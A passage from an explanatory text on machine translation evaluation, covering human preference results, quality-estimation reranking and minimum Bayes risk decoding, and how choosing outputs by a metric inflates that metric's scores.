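
| Translation | Final model better | Equal | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani to Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English to Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

This is the best human evidence for any of the remedies, but it applies only to the training method as a whole. The judges did not see translations from the model trained on MetricX alone or from the version without word alignment, so we cannot tell from their preferences how much each check contributed. This matters little for the language check, since a Korean text is clearly no use to someone who asked for Chinese. The value of the alignment score is less obvious, and the evidence for it comes from spBLEU and output length.

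### Choosing outputs by a metric at decoding time

A developer can create the same gap without training on a metric at all. Many translation systems generate several candidates and use a metric to choose among them. In quality-estimation reranking, the metric scores each candidate without a reference and the system returns the best one. Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses a metric that needs a reference, and lets the other candidates stand in for it:

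$$\hat y = \arg\max_{h \in C} \; \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{r \in C} u(h, r),$$

where $C$ is the set of candidates and $u(h, r)$ is the metric's score for candidate $h$ when $r$ is the reference.

Suppose the candidates are "the old man sold his boat last spring", "the old man sold his boat in spring" and "the elderly man sold his boat last spring", and the metric is the share of positions with the same word. The first sentence matches each of the others in seven of eight positions, while the other two match each other in only six. The first therefore has the highest average and becomes the output, even if the model gave another candidate a higher probability. With a learned metric, the method favours the candidate that the metric scores as closest in meaning to the others.

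Choosing by the metric tends to favour translations whose scores are too high, as well as good translations. If half of the variance in candidates' scores reflects real quality and the other half is independent error, both normally distributed, then choosing the highest-scoring of 16 candidates raises the expected score by 2.5 times the standard deviation of quality, but raises expected quality by only half as much. A developer who reports the same metric will report the full 2.5. A metric with unrelated errors would show only the real improvement, and a closely related metric would show something in between.

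According to *Mending the Holes*, the main finding of *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) is that using the same metric, or a related one, both to choose translations and to evaluate them can severely distort the scores of individual translations and reduce their agreement with human judgement. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* calls this problem metric interference. Evaluating with a different metric is therefore not enough if it resembles the one used to choose the translations.

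The errors can be serious. Yan and colleagues cite a study in which Chantal Amrhein and Rico Sennrich used minimum Bayes risk decoding to examine COMET and found it insensitive to numbers and names. If one candidate gives the price of a boat as 1,250 euros and another as 1,520, such a metric does little to steer the system toward the correct one.

Choosing at decoding time is still less dangerous than training, because it can only return something the model has already written. If one candidate in 1,000 is a bad translation with a perfect score, a set of 16 contains such a candidate only 1.6% of the time. Training can make that output common, as it did with the hotel review. But minimum risk training requires extra computation only once, and the model then translates as fast as before, whereas minimum Bayes risk decoding has to generate and compare candidates for every new sentence.

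In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) ranked systems by automatic metrics and warned that the ranking might favour systems that use quality-estimation reranking or minimum Bayes risk decoding. The WMT organisers released it only to help participants write their system descriptions, and said the official ranking would be based on human evaluation.
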